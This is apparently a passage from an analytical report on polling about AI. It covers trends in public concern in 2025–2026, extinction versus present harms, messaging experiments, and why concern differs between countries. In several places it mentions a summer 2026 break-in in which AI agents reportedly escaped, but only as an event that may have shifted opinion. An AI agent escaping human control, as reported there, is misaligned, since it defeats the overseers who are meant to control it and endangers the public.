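Pollsters worded their questions differently, so the fairest test compares each pollster's earlier and later results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, asked whether AI does more harm than good overall. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI is having a negative impact on society.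 In May, YouGov asked about the pace of AI development, and YouGov (2026) asked about it again in late July.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Was the break-in public before the later poll? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | No |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 31% (May 2025) | 39% (May 2026) | No |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | No |
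| AI is moving too fast (YouGov) | 71% (May 2026) | 63% (late July 2026) | Unclear |
| Negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Yes |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |

The two largest rises, of 11 and 8 points, both came before the break-in. Gallup (2025) interviewed people on May 5–12 and Gallup (2026) on May 4–11, so the whole increase Gallup found came before the events of summer 2026. Semafor reported the result on July 29, which could make it look like a reaction to those events.

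Among adults under 30, the share in Gallup's survey who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% over the same year. That was well above the 30% recorded for this age group in 2023, whereas the figure for the public as a whole, 39%, was close to its 2023 level of 40%.

Quinnipiac's figure did not rise after the break-in. If its September poll was about as precise as its March one, the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The share had been growing by about a point a month, and at that rate would have reached 61% by September. But the question is an imperfect test of the break-in's effect, because someone could be alarmed that AI agents had escaped and still expect AI to be useful in their daily life.

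The Reuters/Ipsos question is better in that respect because it asks about society. The September result was the highest since the series began in March. But the August and September polls each had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between them has a margin of about 4 points. The change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. Many people may also have heard about the break-in before the August poll, in which case the comparison mainly tests the effect of September's warnings.

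YouGov's polls suggest that opinion about the pace of AI did not change after the break-in, although late July may have been too early for the news to have much effect. In May, 71% said AI was moving too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow. In July the figures were 63%, 24% and 2%. The remaining 11% had probably chosen a "not sure" option that YouGov had added since May. Among the people who gave one of the three original answers in July, the split was again 71%, 27% and 2%.

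In late September, 64% of adults told AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, that AI in the United States was developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports no earlier figure for comparison. YouGov's similar figure of 63% does not establish that opinion stayed the same all summer, because AP-NORC drew its sample from a probability panel and YouGov used an opt-in panel. The two polls also differed on the share of respondents who said AI was developing too slowly, which was 8% for AP-NORC and 2% for YouGov.

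The best evidence for a recent rise in concern comes from YouGov's polls on how serious people think AI's risks are. YouGov headlined its September 18–21 poll with the finding that concerns were "rising quickly". However, that poll sampled 1,401 registered voters (YouGov, 2026), while the July poll sampled adult citizens, so comparing the two would mix changes in opinion with differences between registered voters and adult citizens in general. Concern had also been rising well before the summer. YouGov (2025) found that more Americans feared AI would end the human race, and more expected it to harm society, than in March 2025.

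### Did the break-in change anything?

The evidence suggests that most of the shift in opinion happened before the break-in. The break-in may still have had a small effect, since neither Quinnipiac nor Reuters/Ipsos polling can rule out a rise of 2 or 3 points. A reaction as large as the one in 2023, when Pew's figure rose by 14 points, would have shown up in both.

It is harder to tell whether the break-in reinforced existing concern. Someone who thought in March that AI would do more harm than good, and had become certain of it by September, would give Quinnipiac the same answer both times. Concern may also fade without more bad news. In Gallup's survey, the share who saw more harm than good fell by 9 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. The summer's events could have prevented a similar fall in 2026, in which case they affected concern even though the trend was flat.

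The news also did not make autonomous AI most people's main fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Quinnipiac's March release included no such question, so the second share may have been lower before the summer.

The break-in may instead have made AI more salient without making people think it more dangerous. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) provides a baseline from just before the summer, when 27% of voters considered human extinction from AI likely but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Repeating both questions would show whether events had narrowed that gap.

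YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* during a week of warnings about AI in September. But as the Gallup survey shows, a poll's publication date is a poor guide to when people changed their minds.

### Jobs, electricity bills and everyday use

Something other than the break-in must have caused the rise in concern between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Fear of job losses is one possible cause, and it fits the timing well. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by slightly less. In May, YouGov found that 74% of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their families relied on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all.

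Age differences in Gallup's survey complicate this explanation. Adults under 30 were slightly less likely than the average American to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but more likely to think it does more harm than good. Their views of AI's effect on jobs and of AI in general both worsened over the year, so fear for jobs may explain that change better than it explains why young adults are now more negative about AI than the average American.

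Electricity prices are a less convincing cause. In March, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community, and 72% of those opponents, or about 47% of all adults, gave electricity costs as a reason. But between Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, opposition to local data centers rose while the share expecting AI to harm the country did not. People can evidently turn against data centers without becoming more negative about AI.

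Everyday use of AI also grew as opinion became more negative. Between Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 polls, the share of people who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. In the later poll, 50% of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. Trust in AI's answers barely changed, with about a fifth of people trusting its information most or almost all of the time in both years. That trust should have fallen if people had become more negative because they kept seeing AI make mistakes.

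None of these causes rules out a role for the news. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Many people therefore probably formed their views about jobs from news, conversations and other people's experiences. News about layoffs can raise concern in the way Kasperson and colleagues describe, even though layoffs happen gradually, without a single dramatic event like Three Mile Island. The polls are therefore much stronger evidence against a large effect from one break-in than against the influence of news in general.

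### What repeated interviews could show

Most of these polls questioned different people each time. Panel data, which come from interviewing the same people repeatedly, would be better for detecting small changes. If a single poll has a margin of error of m, the margin for the change between two polls of the same size is

- m × √2 if they question different people
- m × √(2 × (1 − r)) if they question the same people, where r is the correlation between their earlier and later answers.

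If each poll's margin of error m is 3 points and answers correlate at 0.64, as in Annenberg's repeated interviews, the margin for a change would be 4.2 points with different people and 2.5 with the same people. Interviewing the same people would therefore make a rise of 3 points, like the one Reuters and Ipsos found, distinguishable from chance. The correlation would probably be somewhat lower for a question with only two answers, so interviewing the same people would reduce the margin by less than these figures suggest.

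A panel could also compare people who heard about the break-in with people who did not. Suppose the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 40% to 46% among those who had heard and from 32% to 35% among those who had not. The increase was 3 points larger in the first group, so the news may have added 3 points to whatever else was affecting everyone.

That estimate would be wrong if people who follow AI news were already growing more worried for other reasons. Researchers would need at least two rounds of interviews before the event to check whether concern had been changing at the same rate in both groups. They would also have to ask in each round whether people had lost work, paid more for electricity or started using AI, to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the news.

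Gallup may be well placed to do this. Bentley University (2024) describes the Gallup Panel, which supplied respondents for the 2024 survey, as a probability-based panel that follows people over time. If the May 2026 respondents came from the same panel, Gallup could interview them again and ask which of the summer's events they had heard about. Their memories of what they knew and when would be unreliable by then, so August was the best time to ask.

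## Whether present harms or human extinction worry people more

Most Americans say they are concerned about both AI's present harms and human extinction when pollsters ask about each separately. When people compare many dangers, extinction usually ranks well down the list. The polls therefore don't fully support the idea that dread drives concern, which predicts that extinction would worry people most because no danger is more catastrophic. They also don't fully support the idea that people worry most about what could happen to them personally, such as job loss and fraud, because several of the dangers ranked above extinction are ones people fear more for society than for themselves.

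### What the polls find

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat). The wording "could potentially" includes small risks, so a person who puts the chance at 1 in 100 can reasonably be concerned. In the poll of voters taken shortly before that summer, only 27% considered extinction from AI likely.

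In the same poll, 52% of people were more concerned about human misuse of AI, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 25% (73 + 52 − 100) must have been concerned about survival but more concerned about misuse. The question separates dangers by who causes them, not by how large or how near they are. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would also choose misuse, so the 52% were not necessarily all more worried about present harms.

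Gallup found in May 2026 that 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. The figure was 84% among people aged 45 to 59. Gallup asked what people expected, but in a June poll described by Konduparty (2026), Reuters/Ipsos asked whether they were worried. In that poll, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, while 37% did not. If the polls are taken at face value, more Americans are concerned about the survival of humanity than about their household's jobs, as the dread explanation predicts.

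Surveys that list many harms side by side give a different result. Anthropic (2026) published a late-2025 survey of 51,993 Americans, who picked the harms that concerned them from a list of 20 and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64%, cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) 56%, and misinformation 52%. No other harm worried a majority, including AI "going rogue", which ranked below criminal use, surveillance and terrorism. As an AI company, Anthropic has a stake in whether the public blames the technology or the people who misuse it.

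*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a smaller survey by the website Clearer Thinking, in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, job loss was fourth, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, was thirteenth. The differences were small, though, and average concern was above "somewhat concerned" for everything except the possibility that AI itself suffers. Both surveys predate the events of summer 2026.

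### Why rating and ranking questions disagree

A yes-or-no question counts the people whose worry passes some level, while a ranking shows which worry is largest. Suppose 100 people all rate their worry about fraud at 7 out of 10 and their worry about extinction at 6, and everyone at 5 or above tells a pollster they are concerned. A yes-or-no poll would correctly report that 100% are concerned about extinction, and a poll that asked them to rank the two would correctly report that 0% are more worried about extinction than about fraud.

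Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes toward human extinction from any cause in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But a separate group of 251 Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

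Results can vary even when people compare the two directly. In two experiments in early 2023, Coleman and colleagues asked people to choose between addressing a current problem and preventing extinction, on a scale from −3 (strongly favor the current problem) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction). The control groups averaged +0.54 in January and −0.68 in March. Only the March group had estimated the chance of extinction before choosing, but it's unclear whether that explains the reversal. I would therefore put little weight on exactly where extinction falls in any one ranking.

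### Whether people worry most about what could happen to them

Personal relevance doesn't explain well how people rank these worries. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. In Anthropic's survey, roughly a fifth of the people who worried about becoming dependent on AI said they would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable tomorrow, compared with roughly a third of those who didn't worry. The people most at risk of dependency were apparently less worried about it.

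The evidence that personal relevance drives worry about job loss is mixed. Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried than those with a high school education or less, which fits that explanation if AI can do more of the work that highly educated people do. But 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried, compared with 70% of those who never used it.

A better explanation may be that people worry about harms they have already seen in some form, and they have never seen a technology end humanity. Anthropic points out that the most common fears it found all have precedents in earlier technology, such as factory automation for job loss and social media for misinformation.

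How these dangers rank may also matter less than it seems. Travis M. found that people who worried about one of the 16 dangers tended to worry about the others, and a single dimension accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. That fits the view that a general feeling about AI influences everything people believe about it.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

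Some critics want less discussion of extinction because they think it distracts from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* counts the editors of *Nature* among them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, registered their predictions in advance and tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

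One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

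The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
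| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so the p-values need adjusting. Even if all the hypotheses were false, about three would pass the usual 5% test by luck. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The fall did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger and in which each participant rated every statement instead of one per category.

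This is good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction does not make people take present harms less seriously a few minutes later. It is weaker evidence against the critics' broader complaint, which also concerns editors, funders and legislators with limited time and money. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly. Some participants also ranked the dangers and decided whether to sign a petition for responsible AI. Those tasks would have tested the complaint more closely, but the article's main text gives neither result. By 2024, extinction had also been in the headlines for a year, so the control group may already have been exposed to the idea.

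In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried about present risks", but none of the three main ratings measured worry. Respondents thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that immediate harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of both about the same.

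### Why extinction does not seem uniquely bad

Oddly, people rate the impact of human extinction about as highly as that of misinformation or biased decisions. This may be partly because a scale that ends at 10 can't show that one harm is thousands of times worse than another. People also seem to judge catastrophes mainly by their immediate victims.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people consider extinction uniquely bad, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The first difference is four times as large if only the deaths matter (80% of humanity compared with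 20%), but the second is larger, and extinction is uniquely bad, if the loss of all future generations matters more.

| Version of the scenario | British people who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
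| Survivors' descendants have a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

In a separate American sample, 78% of people called human extinction bad. But people seldom thought about the lost future until the researchers mentioned it, and a clear majority found extinction uniquely bad only when that future would have been wonderful. A warning that AI will kill everyone therefore emphasizes the deaths, and judged by deaths alone, extinction seems only somewhat worse than a catastrophe with survivors. However, the experiments measured how bad people thought extinction would be, not how much they worried about it.

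People also consider how likely extinction is. The typical American in Coleman and colleagues' first survey put the chance of human extinction within 100 years at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's top priority. In a later experiment, the researchers first asked some people the same question about the death of a city of one million. This lowered the typical threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not lead people to give preventing extinction more priority over healthcare or education.

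Teaching people about expected value (how bad an outcome is multiplied by how likely it is) didn't make them give extinction a higher priority. It lowered their typical estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. People's priorities apparently don't follow from their probability estimates, so persuading them that extinction is more likely may not change what they want governments to do first.

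### The case for concrete messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper's stated aim is to mobilize the public to demand action on AI. They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail:

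- People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them and holding on to their existing beliefs.
- People underestimate exponential growth. An ability that doubles every year will be 1,024 times greater after ten years, but someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat will predict only 11 times.
- People engage less with information that they cannot connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

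They acknowledge having no direct evidence of these effects for AI. Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst overall. The abstract says extinction did worst "across all demographics", but among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth of six.

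The results fit the proposed psychological explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. In focus groups, people discussing AI's dangers to children repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although many of them must be retired, and people without children ranked the children's theme second. Concern for other people explains these responses at least as well as concern for oneself.

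The test also had no control group, so it shows which messages people preferred but not whether any message would change what they do. This is a particular problem for the winning theme, because people in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

As with the polls, the method affects the result. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls, including the foundation's own, were concerned about losing control of AI. In the foundation's five-country survey, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Extinction ranked clearly lower only when people had to choose between messages.

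### Tests that measured what people did

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether worry about AI leads to action. In late 2024 they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, or no statement. A pessimistic statement about jobs and working conditions raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, while optimistic and balanced statements lowered that willingness by about 3 points.

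Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% did. The link came at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. The experiment shows how far intentions can differ from actions, but not which statement led more people to sign, because the researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements participants had read, none of which was about extinction.

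Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, did track which messages led people to sign petitions, though for causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a short conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

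Across the eight strategies in that experiment, the correlation between changing opinions and producing signatures was only 0.18. With so few strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the most convincing messages may still produce the most action. But campaigners can't assume they do, and nearly all the evidence on AI messages measures opinion rather than action.

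Focus groups in summer 2026 suggest that a real incident can make extinction more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in which people reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not convince conservatives. The August script replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to participants. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, which may help explain why it had so little effect on national polls.

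The groups were small, and the August script changed in other ways too, including an open acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Engagious recommends describing present harms first, then the break-in, then future catastrophes, but it does not report testing another order.

Extra detail alone seems to raise concern very little. In the Clearer Thinking survey, half the participants read long descriptions of each danger, including one of superintelligence ending all life on Earth. Their average concern was only 0.14 points higher than the other half's on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey on arguments for AI risk. Its results were so confusing that the researchers ran four versions.

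### What makes people complacent, and how to find out

The best-supported explanations for complacency about extinction are that it seems unlikely and that nothing like it has happened before. Focusing on immediate victims probably adds to the complacency, because it leads people to overlook what makes extinction different from other disasters. The evidence that people are complacent because they avoid thinking about death is weak, and none of these studies tested whether a poor grasp of exponential growth makes people less worried about AI.

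People may also feel that they can do nothing. When Coleman and colleagues asked who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, governments scored 5.78 out of 7 and ordinary citizens 3.04. Someone who answers this way could be quite worried and still see no point in signing a petition.

Existing tests can't show whether extinction messages do badly because of their subject or because they are usually about hypothetical events. An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning people to read about either job loss or extinction, with half of each group reading about a real event and half reading an expert's forecast. The real event could be a company replacing its staff with AI for the job loss group, and the Hugging Face break-in for the extinction group. A control group would read nothing. Everyone would then get a personal link to the same petition for compulsory safety tests,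 so researchers could see who signed.

If dread matters most, the extinction messages should produce more signatures than the job messages, whether they describe real events or forecasts. If personal relevance matters most, the job messages should produce more, especially among people whose own work AI can do. If the main obstacle is that extinction seems implausible, the message about the break-in should produce many more signatures than the forecast of extinction, and the gap between the extinction and job messages should be smaller when both describe real events.

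The experiment would have to be large because so few people sign. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two signing rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If 3% sign after one kind of message and 4% after another, n is about 5,300. Battiston and colleagues had about 2,700 people reading each statement, so even if they had been able to trace the signatures, they would have had only about an even chance of detecting a difference that size.

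## Why concern about AI differs between countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI in international polls. In 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Researchers have tried to explain such gaps through differences in income, trust in government, political systems, cultural values and what people expect AI to do.

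### Which countries worry most

Those two figures come from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report on 25 countries, not including China. Pew interviewed people by phone or face to face in nearly all 25.

| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
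| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

Countries with little concern about AI are not necessarily enthusiastic about it. Excited people outnumbered concerned ones only in Israel and South Korea, and most South Koreans, Germans and Japanese had mixed feelings. In India, about a quarter of people gave no answer. Among those who did, 26% were mainly concerned, still half the American share.

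Two surveys published in September 2026, each covering 37 countries, seem to conflict on how people feel about AI. Pew found a mix of concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). It surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June, and fears about jobs varied sharply with a country's income (The News International, 2026, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*). Days later, Gallup reported that optimism outweighed concern, although worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

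Both results can be right, because a programmer in Nairobi can feel hopeful about AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs. The answer options also matter. Roser points out that 37% of Americans chose the middle option in Pew's recent survey.

Concern about AI already differed between regions before ChatGPT was released. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues) cites a 2020 report in which 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% of Southeast Asians and 11% of East Asians.

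### Who is missing from online surveys

Online surveys probably exaggerate optimism about AI in poorer countries, because there they oversample urban, educated people who are often online. Pew Research Center found that concern was more common among older people, less educated people and those who used the internet less. In Greece, 52% of people online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly.

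Constant users must have made up about 16% of the Greek sample, since 20% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of other Greeks and 47% overall. If they made up half of an online panel, the overall figure would be 36% instead of 47%. This error should be smaller where nearly everyone is online and larger where few people are.

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG on the survey of trust in AI with the widest coverage. They questioned 48,340 adults in 47 countries through online panels between November 2024 and January 2025, and found more favorable attitudes in emerging economies. Some of that difference may arise because people who join online panels in poor countries are unlike the rest of the population.

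### Income and economic growth

In Pew's data, national wealth is only weakly linked to concern. Income per person had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI, so awareness can roughly stand in for income. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between awareness and the share of adults who were mainly concerned comes to 0.36, which could be chance with so few countries. Leaving out people who gave no answer lowers it to 0.23, because missing answers were especially common in India, Nigeria and Turkey, where awareness was low.

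There are large exceptions in both directions. Brazilians were almost as concerned as Americans, although only 22% of them had heard a lot about AI. In Japan, 53% had heard a lot, but only 28% were mainly concerned.

*WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025) found that people in richer and better-educated countries were less likely to say they understood AI, trusted it or expected it to change their lives, based on a 2023 survey of 31 countries. The title stands for "Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic".

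But education seems to have the opposite effect within countries. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. So sending more people to university would not necessarily make a country's people more worried, and Howell's result may be due to something else that educated countries have in common.

Recent growth might matter more than wealth, since people whose lives have improved along with technology have reason to expect further improvement. GZERO Media (2026) reports that optimists about AI often expect it to bring economic growth and wider opportunities. None of the studies here tests whether past growth produces that optimism. Italy and Japan have both grown slowly for decades, yet Italians were far more concerned than Japanese people.

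### Trust in government

People may worry less about AI if they trust their government to control it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Concern was lower in India and Israel (19% and 21%) than in the United States and Greece (50% and 47%).

Much of this trust can't be a judgement about AI policy. In India, 89% of adults trusted the government to regulate AI, but only 46% had heard even a little about AI. At least 43% therefore trusted the government to regulate AI without having said they had heard of it, and they were probably expressing confidence in the government in general.

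The American figures are evidence against a simple effect of trust in regulation on concern about AI. In 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with a much smaller share of Democrats, yet the two parties were about equally concerned. If trust lowers concern, something else must have raised it among Republicans or lowered it among Democrats.

### Democracy

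Public acceptance of AI tends to be higher in less democratic countries. *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper from Hungary (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), combined the Melbourne and KPMG survey with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. It used regression to estimate how much attitudes change with each extra point on the index, with and without controlling for other differences between countries.

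| Held constant | Acceptance of AI | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Demographics, education and income | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
| All of these | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

With other factors held constant, a country that scores five points higher on democracy scores about 0.23 points lower on acceptance of AI, which is measured on a seven-point scale. Democracy's links with acceptance and perceived trustworthiness remain statistically significant, but its link with trust does not.

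Kiss and Rosa-García's result held when they excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used other democracy indices. It also held with democracy scores from 2017, which makes it less likely that the AI boom explains the result by having changed both attitudes and political systems. For acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, the result also held after they controlled for individualism.

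The most important control is AI literacy, which reduces the estimated effect of political systems on acceptance by about three quarters. But this measure partly reflects how well people think they understand and use AI. People who like AI may rate themselves highly, and so may people who tend to choose high numbers on any scale. Controlling for literacy could therefore remove some of the real effect of political systems or hide a difference in how people answer surveys.

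The full model also has 11 explanatory variables for only 47 countries, so small changes in the data could alter its estimates. It explains acceptance and trust rather than fear. An earlier study found that Chinese participants accepted AI more than German participants did, but found no such difference in their fear.

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained official decisions may object less to unexplained decisions by AI. Howell considers another possibility, that people whose officials are corrupt or inconsistent may prefer decisions by an algorithm. She also suggests that AI regulation makes people in Western democracies think AI is unsafe.

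Pew's figures do not fit a simple version of that last idea. All nine European Union members that Pew surveyed are subject to the EU's AI Act, yet the share of people who were mainly concerned ranged from 29% in Germany to 50% in Italy. Concern was also high in the United States, which had no comparable national law.

### Cultural values

Psychologists have long suspected that new technology causes more worry in cultures where people find uncertainty threatening. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede called this quality uncertainty avoidance and scored countries on it. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) compared the scores of ten European countries with the answers of 7,855 people in the November 2019 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll.

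People in countries with higher scores were more likely to worry that AI would leave them with nobody to complain to or make it unclear who was responsible for an accident, but they were no more likely to worry about discrimination.

The evidence for these effects is weaker than it looks. In the raw data, uncertainty avoidance had a correlation of only 0.024 with worry about having nobody to complain to. The larger effect appears only when Wilczek and colleagues control for each country's type of media system. Because this groups the ten countries into five pairs, the estimate then depends on differences within each pair.

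| Pair | Uncertainty avoidance scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic and Poland | 74 and 93 | 19 |
| Italy and France | 75 and 86 | 11 |
| Sweden and Denmark | 29 and 23 | 6 |
| Austria and Germany | 70 and 65 | 5 |
| Ireland and the United Kingdom | 35 and 35 | 0 |

Any other difference between countries that affects how people answer could produce the same result. Having nearly 8,000 respondents doesn't solve this problem, because the comparison still covers only ten countries, with one score each.

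### Jobs that people do not want AI to take

Dong and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a person should be to do each job well. They then rated how much of each quality AI could ever have, and how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

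Dana, the invented American nurse, might say that a care worker needs to score 95 for warmth and 80 for competence, and that AI could score 40 and 90. AI would meet her standard for competence but not for warmth. Dong and colleagues counted how many of the eight standards AI met for each person and job, and predicted that people would be less afraid of AI when it met more standards.

The prediction was right but explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual fear. It explained 40% of the variation in average fear across countries and jobs, largely because averaging removes individual differences, as it also does in studies of dread. Once the model accounted for some jobs causing more fear in every country, the share explained fell from 40% to 15%. AI judges ranked first or second for fear in all 20 countries, and people feared them more than the model predicted.

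Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. It did not correlate significantly with national income, the rule of law, religiosity or five of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which did not include uncertainty avoidance. With only 20 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed moderate correlations.

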